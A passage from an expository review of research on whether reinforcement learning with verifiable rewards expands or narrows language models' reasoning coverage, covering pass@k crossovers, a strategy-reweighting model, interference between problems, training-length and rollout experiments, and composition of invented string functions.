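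Wu and colleagues found both large gains and large losses in ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained for unusually long on varied tasks. On one graph-coloring task, the base model's pass@1 rounded to zero and its pass@8 was 2.3%, while ProRL's pass@1 was 88.1%. The base model reached 90.1% with 4,096 attempts, so it could already solve most of the problems, but only rarely. Across a broader set of mathematics, science, programming and factual questions, with thousands of attempts at each, ProRL solved 36 problems that the base model did not, but failed on 163 that the base model solved.

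The support argument does not explain those 163 losses. A revised version of the paper works out what would happen if training adjusted the model's responses to each problem separately. The ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct response by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The success rate on each problem could only rise, so pass@k could not fall at any k. Real training must therefore depart from this ideal somehow, and one candidate is that problems share parameters.

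### A model with shared strategies

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a simple model of this sharing. The language model has a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed success rate on each problem. It picks a strategy at random, using the same probabilities for every problem, and training changes only these probabilities.

Let w_j be the probability, or weight, of strategy j, and f_j its success rate averaged over all problems. The current mix of strategies has an average success rate of R, so strategy j has an expected advantage of f_j − R. Liu assumes an idealized update, the natural policy gradient, under which the logarithm of each weight grows in proportion to this advantage. R is the same for every strategy, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. After training time t,

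w_j(t) = w_j(0) × exp(t × f_j) / sum over all strategies i of [w_i(0) × exp(t × f_i)]

Training multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(training time × average success) and then rescales the weights, which is called an exponential tilt. Training time here depends on the learning rate and the KL penalty as well as the number of steps.

Suppose there are two strategies. Strategy A is the only one that works on 80% of problems, where it succeeds 90% of the time. Strategy B is the only one that works on the other 20%, where it succeeds half the time. Their average success rates are 0.72 and 0.10, so the ratio of A's weight to B's grows as exp(0.62t). Starting from an even mix, the scores develop as follows:

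| Training time t | Weight of B | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.3 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.06% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

When the mix is 98% A and 2% B, the trained model is still ahead with three attempts (k = 3), at 0.80 against 0.78, but behind with four (k = 4), at 0.81 against 0.86.

In this example, most of the gain in accuracy comes before most of the loss in coverage. Yue and colleagues saw the same order in their long GRPO run, and the example suggests why. Once A dominates, further training adds little to accuracy but keeps dividing B's weight by a growing factor. Between times 6.3 and 12, pass@1 rises by about one point while pass@64 falls by nine.

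B loses weight even on the problems that only B can solve, because the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of problem would use B on those problems and A on the rest, and would solve 82% on the first attempt without losing any coverage. Liu proves more generally that if every problem had its own strategy weights and training followed the exact gradient, no problem's success rate would ever fall. In this account, coverage shrinks because the model does not fully match its strategy to the problem.

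### When a gain must have a cost

Liu's "no free lunch" theorem gives conditions under which any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. The main condition, exclusive specialization, is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some group of problems. The strategies' weights add up to 1, so an update that raises one must lower another, and the model's success rate then falls on the problems that depend on the weakened strategy.

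Complete exclusivity is unrealistic, and it conflicts with an assumption in the preprint's appendix that every strategy has some success on every problem. A weaker condition avoids this conflict: each strategy needs some problems on which it succeeds at a rate of at least d while every other strategy succeeds at a rate of at most ε. With M strategies, the theorem holds if (M − 1)ε < d/2. For ten strategies and d = 0.5, each of the other strategies must have a success rate below about 2.8% on those problems.

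Training can lower the success rate on some problem without making the curves cross. To guarantee a crossing, Liu adds a condition called fine coverage, which requires that the base model's hardest problems be solvable only by strategies whose average success is below that of the base model's whole mix. Training takes weight away from all of these strategies, so the lowest success rate falls further. At large k, the remaining failures come almost entirely from the hardest problems, so the base model must eventually score higher. The two-strategy example meets the condition because the problems that need B are the hardest and B's average success of 0.10 is below the mix's 0.41.

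Some gains cost nothing. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, moving weight to it does no harm. A strategy that is nearly as good as the specialists can have the same effect. Liu gives an example with three problems and three strategies:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
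| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shifting weight away from a strategy can leave success no lower on any problem, even when that strategy is the best one for some problem. In this example, each strategy is the best on one problem. Moving six points of weight from strategy 1 and four from strategy 2 to strategy 3 leaves success on problem 1 unchanged, raises it on problem 2 by 0.2 points, and raises it on problem 3 by 5 points.

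No free gain exists exactly when one can assign every problem a positive importance so that all strategies have the same weighted success. In the two-strategy example, an importance of 5 for A's problems and 9 for B's gives both strategies a weighted success of 4.5, so any gain on some problems requires a loss on others.

Liu claims that the theorem settles the dispute over RLVR: "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier; it can only move along it." That conclusion holds for Liu's mathematical model, but mostly because the model fixes the list of strategies and their success rates. Training therefore cannot improve a strategy, combine two strategies into a new one, or teach the language model to recognize which strategy a problem needs. A strategy that identified the type of problem and then chose strategy A or B would do at least as well as either one on every problem. If this strategy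 were already on the list, the theorem would allow a gain on some problems without a loss on others. If it were not, Liu's model could not represent learning it. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether RLVR can produce such strategies.

The empirical support is also limited, because Liu did not train a language model. Liu checked the algebra on thousands of simulated cases and illustrated it with published scores for Qwen2.5-7B. On Omni-MATH, GRPO's lead over the base model shrinks from 14.9 points at k = 1 to 3.0 at k = 64, and GRPO trails by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH500, no crossover occurs up to k = 256, and Liu notes that any loss in coverage would lie beyond the measured range. This makes the prediction of an eventual crossover hard to refute with any finite number of attempts.

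### How often the curves can cross

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, proves that the pass@k curves before and after training cross at most once if two conditions hold. The first is that a problem's success rate after training depends only on its rate before. The second is that training helps problems on one side of a single break-even starting success rate and hurts those on the other.

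Liu gives a more general limit that needs neither condition. It uses the share of problems with a success rate at or below a given value, before and after training. As that value rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two shares can change sign, and the curves can cross at most as many times as it does. Yang proves the same limit and credits Liu with finding it at about the same time.

Liu also states that the curves can cross at most once whenever training preserves the order of difficulty. This is wrong without Yang's requirement of a single break-even point, as a small change to the two-strategy example shows. Suppose that 70% of problems need A and yield to it 90% of the time, 10% need A but yield only 10% of the time, and 20% need B and yield half the time. Training moves the mix from 50/50 to 80% A and 20% B:

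| Kind of problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, needs A | 45% | 72% |
| Needs B | 25% | 10% |
| Hard, needs A | 5% | 8% |

The order of difficulty stays the same, but the curves cross twice. The trained model leads 53% to 37% with one attempt, trails 88.7% to 92.7% with ten, and leads again 99.3% to 98.7% with forty. The general limit still holds, since it allows two crossings. Fine coverage fails because the hardest problems depend on the favored strategy. A crossover measured at moderate k therefore does not prove that the base model stays ahead at larger k.

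### Equally hard problems with different outcomes

Yang also checked whether published crossovers could be due to chance, using a test that requires statistical support for both an early gain and a later loss. Nine public models were tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only SimpleRL-Zoo's Qwen2.5-7B model passed, and only before correction for the number of tests. It was one of four SimpleRL-Zoo models in the group that Yue and colleagues had also used, all of which crossed visibly on Yang's set of 1,000 problems. Many of these comparisons had too few problems to detect a small loss reliably.

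The test used 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and it confirmed crossovers for ProRL and another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR. Both scored about two points below their base model at k = 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss, and one of them, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, scored above its base model at every k up to 128.

In the same data, a problem's initial difficulty does not determine how training changes the success rate on it. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Chance does not explain the difference, because ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half of its attempts and 52 times in the other.

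On average, training improved success on hard problems, but a minority of them accounted for the loss of coverage. For each of the two smaller models, the base model solved 33 problems at least once that the trained model never solved, compared with about a dozen that only the trained model solved. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such an imbalance.

Yang reports that the crossover disappears when the 33 lost problems are left out. At k = 128 this must happen, because removing every loss can leave only gains. On the lost problems, more than 99% of attempts ended normally with a boxed answer, so the models did not fail because their output was cut off. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In about half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

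A popular wrong answer could have this effect under Yang's modified tilt, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power before applying the reward. Suppose the power is 2, the reward multiplies the weight of correct responses by 5, and the base model has a 10% chance of writing the single correct response to each of two problems. On the first problem, the remaining 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong responses. On the second, it is all on one wrong response. The update raises the success rate from 10% to 85% on the first problem but lowers it to 6% on the second.

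The standard objective with a KL penalty corresponds to a power of 1, at which both problems would improve equally, to 36%. The power in Yang's explanation therefore has to represent some other feature of real training, one that favors responses that are already likely, whether or not they are correct.

Controlled experiments provide some support for it. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO, and the average number of different answers per problem fell from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it only to 8.6. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem. With all 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. However, the test confirmed the crossover for only one GRPO version, and the supervised training used different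 data, a smaller set of problems with worked solutions. Using 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per group made little difference to how GRPO changed success rates across problems of different difficulty.

### Accuracy and entropy

A narrowing of answers should also appear as a fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula linking the two during training:

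R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is the entropy of the model's output, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and the formula gives a maximum of b − a at zero entropy.

Liu derives a more general relationship from the exponential tilt. Let b now be the success rate of the best strategy, and let κ describe how quickly the number of strategies increases as one moves away from the best. After training time t, the average shortfall from the best strategy is about κ/t. The number of strategies with substantial weight is proportional to t^(−κ), and entropy is roughly the logarithm of that number. Eliminating t gives

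b − R ≈ a × exp(H / κ)

With κ = 1, this is the earlier formula, and halving the number of strategies in use halves the shortfall. With κ = 2, the same halving reduces the shortfall by only about 29%. The derivation assumes that all strategies start with equal weight and covers only the middle of training, so it does not justify extending the curve to zero entropy.

Cui and colleagues also measured a different kind of entropy from the one in Liu's formula. Theirs is uncertainty over the next token, while Liu's concerns the choice of strategy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL had higher token entropy than its base model (0.52 compared with 0.44) but lower entropy in its final answers (0.66 compared with 1.30). DAPO-32B showed the same pattern. A model can therefore lose some of its range of answers even if its token entropy stays high during training.

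Lower answer entropy does not necessarily mean lower coverage, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes. The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* contains a counterexample to the first version's claim that any RLVR update lowers entropy. If a model answers correctly 10% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, raising its success rate to 50% increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. Losing variety reduces coverage only when it removes correct solutions to problems that the remaining methods do not solve.

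### Interference between problems

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of loss during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four solutions to each problem from the base model. They then tracked how updates changed the probability of the correct solutions, including solutions to problems outside the current batch.

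As training continued, updates increasingly lowered the probability of these solutions, an effect the researchers call negative interference. Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same training runs, stronger negative interference was associated with larger drops in pass@128.

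The two-strategy example is a simple case of interference. When A and B have equal weights, the formula for a single training step gives K = +0.5 between two uses of the same strategy and K = −0.5 between a use of A and a use of B. Every reward for A therefore lowers the probability of B. Training on problems that need B has the opposite effect, because failed attempts with A have a negative advantage when another attempt in the group succeeds. But once B's weight falls to 2%, the success rate on these problems is 1%. Most groups of eight rollouts then contain no success, so these problems mostly stop contributing to training.

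Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as winner-take-all, in which the problems that the base model already often solves receive most of the training signal and performance on the others declines. The pattern appears less uniform in Yang's data, where performance on hard problems improved on average and collapsed on only a few.

The interference measure tracks particular solutions that the base model wrote, and these can become unlikely after training because the model now writes longer or differently organized solutions to the same problems. The correlation with falling pass@k makes it less likely that only style has changed. But both quantities tend to change during training, so the correlation does not establish that interference causes the loss. A direct test would reduce interference while keeping the amount of training the same, then check whether the model can again solve the problems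 it had lost.

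## Changing the length, scale or problem selection of training

If training on some problems makes a model worse at others, the choice of problems and the length of training should affect how much coverage it loses. Several groups have tried changing these, and others have sampled many more rollouts per problem or trained a much larger model.

### When further training stops helping

Chen and colleagues, who used the lenient scoring of boxed answers, also tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy as they trained it on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem. During the first five epochs, accuracy rose on both the training problems and MATH-500. Over the next fifteen, it rose from 68.7% to 77.1% on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on MATH-500.

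Those fifteen epochs raised average pass@1 on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered average pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the run, the share of problems on which at least seven of the eight rollouts were correct grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end the model was spending most of its training on problems it had nearly mastered.

The researchers call this overtraining, which means training on a problem after it has stopped contributing to the score of interest. For pass@256, a problem reaches that point very early. If a model solves it with probability 1/8, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is

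(7/8)^256 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−15

One success in eight rollouts therefore puts the estimated pass@256 very close to 1. Further training on the problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but cannot noticeably raise its contribution to coverage.

This calculation treats the observed success rate as the true one, but the observed rate can be too high or too low. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Underestimates are more common. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts, but will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. The problems with no observed success therefore include many that the model can already solve within 256 attempts, as well as some that it can't.

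### Problems gained and lost

A model's average score can fall even as it learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues looked for such problems among 976 from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and missed the other 265. After two epochs of ordinary RLVR, the model solved 70 of the 265. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

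Some of these changes are due to luck. The researchers calculated that if a model's success rate has not changed and it solves a problem five times across two equal sets of attempts, there is about a 3% chance that all five successes fall in the second set. At epoch 20, only three of the 38 gains rested on five or more successes. Of the 152 losses, 32 were on problems that the base model had solved at least five times.

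Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses of that size, so 32 losses against 3 gains is strong evidence of lost coverage and much weaker evidence of new coverage. One of the gains had at least ten successes, which is unlikely to be luck, so the number of real gains is probably small but not zero.

Over six checkpoints, the model solved 134 of the 265 missed problems at least once, but some of these successes may be due to chance, since each checkpoint added more attempts. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.1% has a 78% chance of being solved at least once in 1,536 attempts. These counts also put the base model's coverage of OlympiadBench at about 71%, compared with 78.5% under the lenient scoring rule in the main results, so the tracking may have used a stricter rule. If it did, some of the newly solved problems may be ones that the model could already solve but whose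 answers it did not format properly.

The early gains also show a gap in the saturation argument, which considers only how an update affects performance on the problem it came from. Even in the first epoch, most updates came from problems with at least one successful attempt, and training on those may have helped the model with harder ones.

### Learning only from failures

Chen and colleagues next trained separate models on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in eight rollouts, re-sorting the problems as training went on. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline grew with the success rate.

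A model trained with standard GRPO would learn nothing from these problems. The runs instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so every update on an unsolved problem made the sampled responses less likely.

Lowering the probability of wrong answers can help because it raises the probability of other answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 90% of the time, the correct answer 0.1% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If training cuts the common wrong answer to 80% and the others keep their relative probabilities, the correct answer doubles to 0.2%. Pass@256 on that problem then rises from 23% to 40%, even though the model never sampled a correct solution during training. Rewarding a correct solution, by contrast, lowers the probability of everything else, including other correct solutions.

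In practice, the freed probability may go to other wrong answers. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of choosing hard problems from the effect of learning from failures, because problems with no successes produce only negative updates and problems with eight successes produce only positive ones.

Zhu and colleagues had already argued for putting more weight on failures in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Their method, weighted REINFORCE, learns from both kinds of rollout but reduces the weight of correct ones. In the run that Chen and colleagues used to test further changes, it lost less than half as much pass@256 on OlympiadBench and Minerva as ordinary REINFORCE had:

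| Training | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | OlympiadBench: pass@256 | Minerva: pass@1 | Minerva: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| The same, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

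Bayesian Boundary Gating, the researchers' own method, uses each problem's number of successes in eight rollouts to estimate how much the problem could still add to coverage, and weights the updates by that estimate. About two thirds of the weight goes to problems with no successes and nearly all the rest to those with one or two. Problems with four or more get none.

The two simpler changes recovered most of the lost coverage but lowered pass@1 by between half a point and four points. The full method restored coverage to the base model's level on these benchmarks but did not raise it meaningfully higher. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a trainer can avoid most of the loss, but weaker evidence that the model gains new coverage. They used one 7-billion-parameter model, one training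 set and a single run of each method.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposed almost the reverse selection. The base model first attempts each problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, the model trains on the problem with GRPO. If all fail, the only update is a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses to that problem close to the base model's. This penalty is meant to protect solutions that are too rare for GRPO to reinforce. Zhou reports an average pass@256 of 73.0% on Omni-MATH test problems over three runs, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

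These results need independent confirmation. Zhou describes the GRPO runs as new, with 1,000 updates each, but the first run's pass@1 and pass@256 on Omni-MATH and MATH500 exactly match the four scores Yue and colleagues published for GRPO after 150 steps. Zhou also lists an average of 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved, but only 201 among all problems, so the two figures cannot be counts from the same set.

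### Where a solution goes missing

A trained model might lose a method because it can no longer carry the method out or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these two causes using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). A program can list every solution to puzzles this small, so the researchers could measure how many a model found as well as whether it found any.

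They followed two training runs, one with PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and the other a public series of GRPO checkpoints from the instruction-tuned version of that model:

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
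| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage more than doubled and then fell by about a third. The final model still covered more problems than the base model, so whether training broadened or narrowed coverage depends on which earlier model the final one is compared with. Much of the early rise may come from learning to use a valid format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had one. The later fall was real, because the final model could not solve 33 problems that the step-50 model had solved, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

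Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the operation that follows it. They then measured the probability that two PPO checkpoints, from steps 25 and 275, assigned to each token of the valid solutions. Between these checkpoints, the average token up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely, while the average token after it became only about 1.3 times less likely. The GRPO run showed the same contrast.

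Next, they supplied an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish. The final PPO model completed a valid solution from a chosen group in 1.8% of attempts without the opening and 21.2% with it. Some improvement was inevitable because the opening puts the model in the right group, but choosing the remaining steps at random would have succeeded only about 7% of the time.

The model had used 28 openings at step 50 that it never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings at step 275, it still completed 52.9% of attempts, about the same share as at step 50. This fits the account in which training changes how often the model uses each strategy without making it worse at carrying them out.

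Countdown solutions are only a few operations long, so the opening matters more than it would in a long proof. Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used and the trained model had not, and it went on to reach a correct answer in 85.0% of cases on the word problems of GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. They also found that mistakes after the opening become a larger obstacle as solutions get longer.

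If the lost solutions are still in the model, some should be recoverable without new training data. Zhou and Li averaged some of the final model's later layers with the same layers from training step 50. On 100 test puzzles, the share of valid solutions found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss in pass@1. Prompting the model to try a different method helped much less.

Training before RLVR also appears to matter. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, an open model series, went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then RLVR. Across six mathematics benchmarks, RLVR raised its pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the variety of its first calculations fell only slightly. In the SimpleRL-Zoo model of the same size, which went straight from pretraining to RLVR, pass@64 barely changed and the variety of first calculations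 fell by 30%. The OLMo-3 result shows that RLVR can raise accuracy without greatly narrowing how a model begins its solutions. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that the extra training stages caused the different results.

### Adding a few worked solutions

A trainer can supply some of what a model is missing on problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. At the start of each round, they measured how many attempts, up to 256, the current model needed to solve each training problem. They then picked the ten easiest problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and the ten easiest that it did not solve at all.

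A stronger model writes solutions to these twenty problems, and the model being trained learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then train it with GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes both unsolved problems and enough solvable ones to provide a training signal. In the next round, they measure the improved model again and move on to harder problems.

Cai and colleagues tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gains appeared across model families, so they are less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Qwen's training data.

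The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each. If each benchmark counts equally, one extra AIME problem moves a model's average by 1.1 points, and lucky guesses are common on AIME at 256 attempts. The method also combines reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning could have done alone. But it uses only twenty solutions per round, far fewer than ordinary distillation. If the result holds up, a few examples may be enough to introduce new methods that reinforcement learning can then make reliable.

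### Longer training and more rollouts

Nvidia's ProRL used much longer training. Its second version, ProRLv2, ran for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and the logic puzzles of Reasoning Gym. The developers periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current model, so the penalty slowed change without permanently tying the model to its starting point.

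Other researchers have cited ProRL as evidence that long training can extend what a model solves, but independent tests have given mixed results. On the graph-coloring task where Wu and colleagues found a large first-attempt gain, the base model already solved 90.1% of the problems when given 4,096 attempts at each. If every problem were equally hard, about one attempt in 1,800 would succeed, and 16 rollouts would include a correct one about 0.9% of the time. Over thousands of training steps, even that rate would give the model some correct answers to learn from.

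The base model's low first-attempt accuracy on this task therefore left much room for improvement, and the correct answers it occasionally produced over many attempts gave training something to reinforce. Training made the task practical for the model but not newly solvable in the strict sense. Where the base model was already fairly capable, ProRL lost coverage, both in the broader comparison by Wu and colleagues and on Yang's competition problems. Training a model for equally long on puzzles it could already solve moderately well would directly test whether the base model's weakness explains the large gain.

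ProRL's improvement levelled off at about 3,000 steps, and further training with the usual 16 rollouts per problem lowered its mathematics scores. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem, and the scores rose again, so the plateau was not a fixed limit of the model or of reinforcement learning.

The most direct benefit of a larger group is a better chance of finding a rare solution. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. Larger groups also waste fewer problems. Even at a success rate of 1%, more than 99% of groups of 512 contain at least one success.

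Liu and colleagues give a further reason, which concerns the responses that the model did not sample. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving one correct response, a 10% chance of giving another, and a 40% chance of giving one of many wrong ones. In a simplified training update, the algorithm samples only the second correct response and rewards it. The update raises that response's score and lowers the scores of the unsampled responses, with the largest reductions for the most common ones. The first correct response loses more probability than the second gains, so the model becomes less likely to answer correctly.

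This side effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, because common responses are then almost always sampled. Its expected size for a response with probability p depends on p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts. For p = 1%, going from 16 to 512 rollouts makes this term about 150 times smaller. The researchers also simulated training on a single problem with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. Some correct answers became less likely as training continued with few rollouts, but all of them gained probability when the number of rollouts was very large.

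They conclude from this that sufficient exploration lets RLVR acquire new knowledge without forgetting. The analysis does not support such a broad claim because it covers one problem at a time and ignores interference between problems, the leading explanation for lost coverage. Even 512 rollouts will miss a solution about 95% of the time if each rollout has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Higher benchmark scores could also come from greater reliability alone. To show that BroRL widened coverage, the researchers would need to compare it with ProRL's original base model, problem by problem, over thousands of attempts.

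### A trillion-parameter run

Yue and colleagues had suggested that larger models might behave differently. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. They started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning, sampled 16 rollouts per problem, and rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. During this first stage, they raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

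Early in the run, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The researchers describe this as a discovery phase, in which the model finds reasoning methods it had not used before, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it learns to use them reliably. Chen and colleagues saw a similar order in their much smaller model, which gained most of its newly solved problems early.

The early rise is evidence against the view that RLVR only reduces coverage, but pass@1024 could rise without any new method of reasoning. A pretrained model may fail because it formats its answers badly, which early training corrects quickly. Longer responses may also let the model finish solutions it could already begin. The levelling off is ambiguous too, because once a model can solve nearly every problem in a test within 1,024 attempts, its score can barely increase. The measurements cover only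 early training, so they do not rule out a later decline like the one in Countdown.

The size of the pretrained model affected accuracy. After 3,600 steps, the trillion-parameter model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 71.7% after 5,200 steps of the same kind of training. But when Tang and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's solutions, it reached 86.2%. The smaller model was therefore large enough to perform much better than it did after its own reinforcement learning, but that training had not enabled it to find those solutions or settle on them reliably.

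The choice of algorithm affects this search. Tang and colleagues replaced GRPO's usual clipping, which limits the influence of rare tokens, with a method that caps each token's weight but lets every token contribute to the update. In tests on the smaller model, algorithms that gave unlikely tokens more influence learned faster and more quickly reduced the number of problems on which every rollout failed. They were also more likely to become unstable, and one run without a KL penalty collapsed.

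Tang and colleagues nevertheless regard pretraining as a firm upper limit. They argue that reinforcement learning cannot invent a mathematical concept or proof technique that is missing from the pretraining data. Their experiments do not test this claim. Testing it would require removing a technique from the pretraining data, or inventing a new one, and then checking whether the model could learn it from rewards alone.

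### What frontier systems can show

The strongest commercial models do better still. Tang and colleagues list first-attempt AIME 2026 scores of 98.3% for GPT-5.5, 98.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.5% for their own model after a second stage of reinforcement learning. On IMOAnswerBench, a harder test based on olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 scored 91.4% and their model scored 72.7%.

Such scores do not prove that reinforcement learning at a large enough scale creates new abilities. OpenAI and Google have not released the pretrained models behind these systems, so outside researchers cannot measure what the models could do before reinforcement learning. Successive versions may also differ in their pretraining data, size, distillation from other models and time spent on each answer, any of which could account for part of the gap. For OLMo-3, by contrast, Zhou and Li could measure coverage immediately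 before and after the RLVR stage because its developers released both checkpoints.

Research-level mathematics raises the same difficulty. A new proof of an open problem is stronger evidence of ability than a contest score, because the model cannot have memorized a proof that did not exist. It shows that the whole system, including any tools and any search over many attempts, can reach results that people had not, but it does not show which part of the system made this possible. If a trained model finds the proof once in a hundred attempts, its base model might have found it once in a million, in which case reinforcement learning made a possible result practical to find. The base model might also have had no realistic chance of finding it.

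To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools and computing budget as the trained model, let it make very many attempts, and check its proofs just as strictly. Even if the base model failed every time, it might have succeeded with more attempts.

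## Experiments with invented skills

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text a model was trained on in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a method that appears after reinforcement learning is new to the model. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by inventing skills that pretraining text is very unlikely to contain. They train a model on some of these skills before reinforcement learning and withhold others, so they know which ones are new to it.

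Most of these experiments concern composition, which means combining skills that the model learned separately.

### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_2, so the model could not guess what a function does from its name. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on.

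The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. The model attempted 50,000 Level 1 problems ten times each, with the definitions in the prompts. The researchers kept the correct attempts, dropped problems that the model always solved, and deleted the definitions from the prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 remaining examples, which made it memorize what each function does.

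During reinforcement learning, the model saw only function names and earned a reward for the correct final string. The researchers used one group of functions for this training and a second group for testing. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had not been rewarded for combining them.

One Level 3 test problem is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), which the model has to work out from the inside:

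| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| func_2 | Removes vowels | htk |
| func_14 | Doubles every character | hhttkk |
| func_10 | Alternates lower and upper case | hHtTkK |

Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "hToEk". It addressed only func_14 and confused it with the function that alternates case. After reinforcement learning on single functions, it answered "hTk", leaving out the doubling. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it first doubled the letters of the original string, then corrected itself and gave the right answer.

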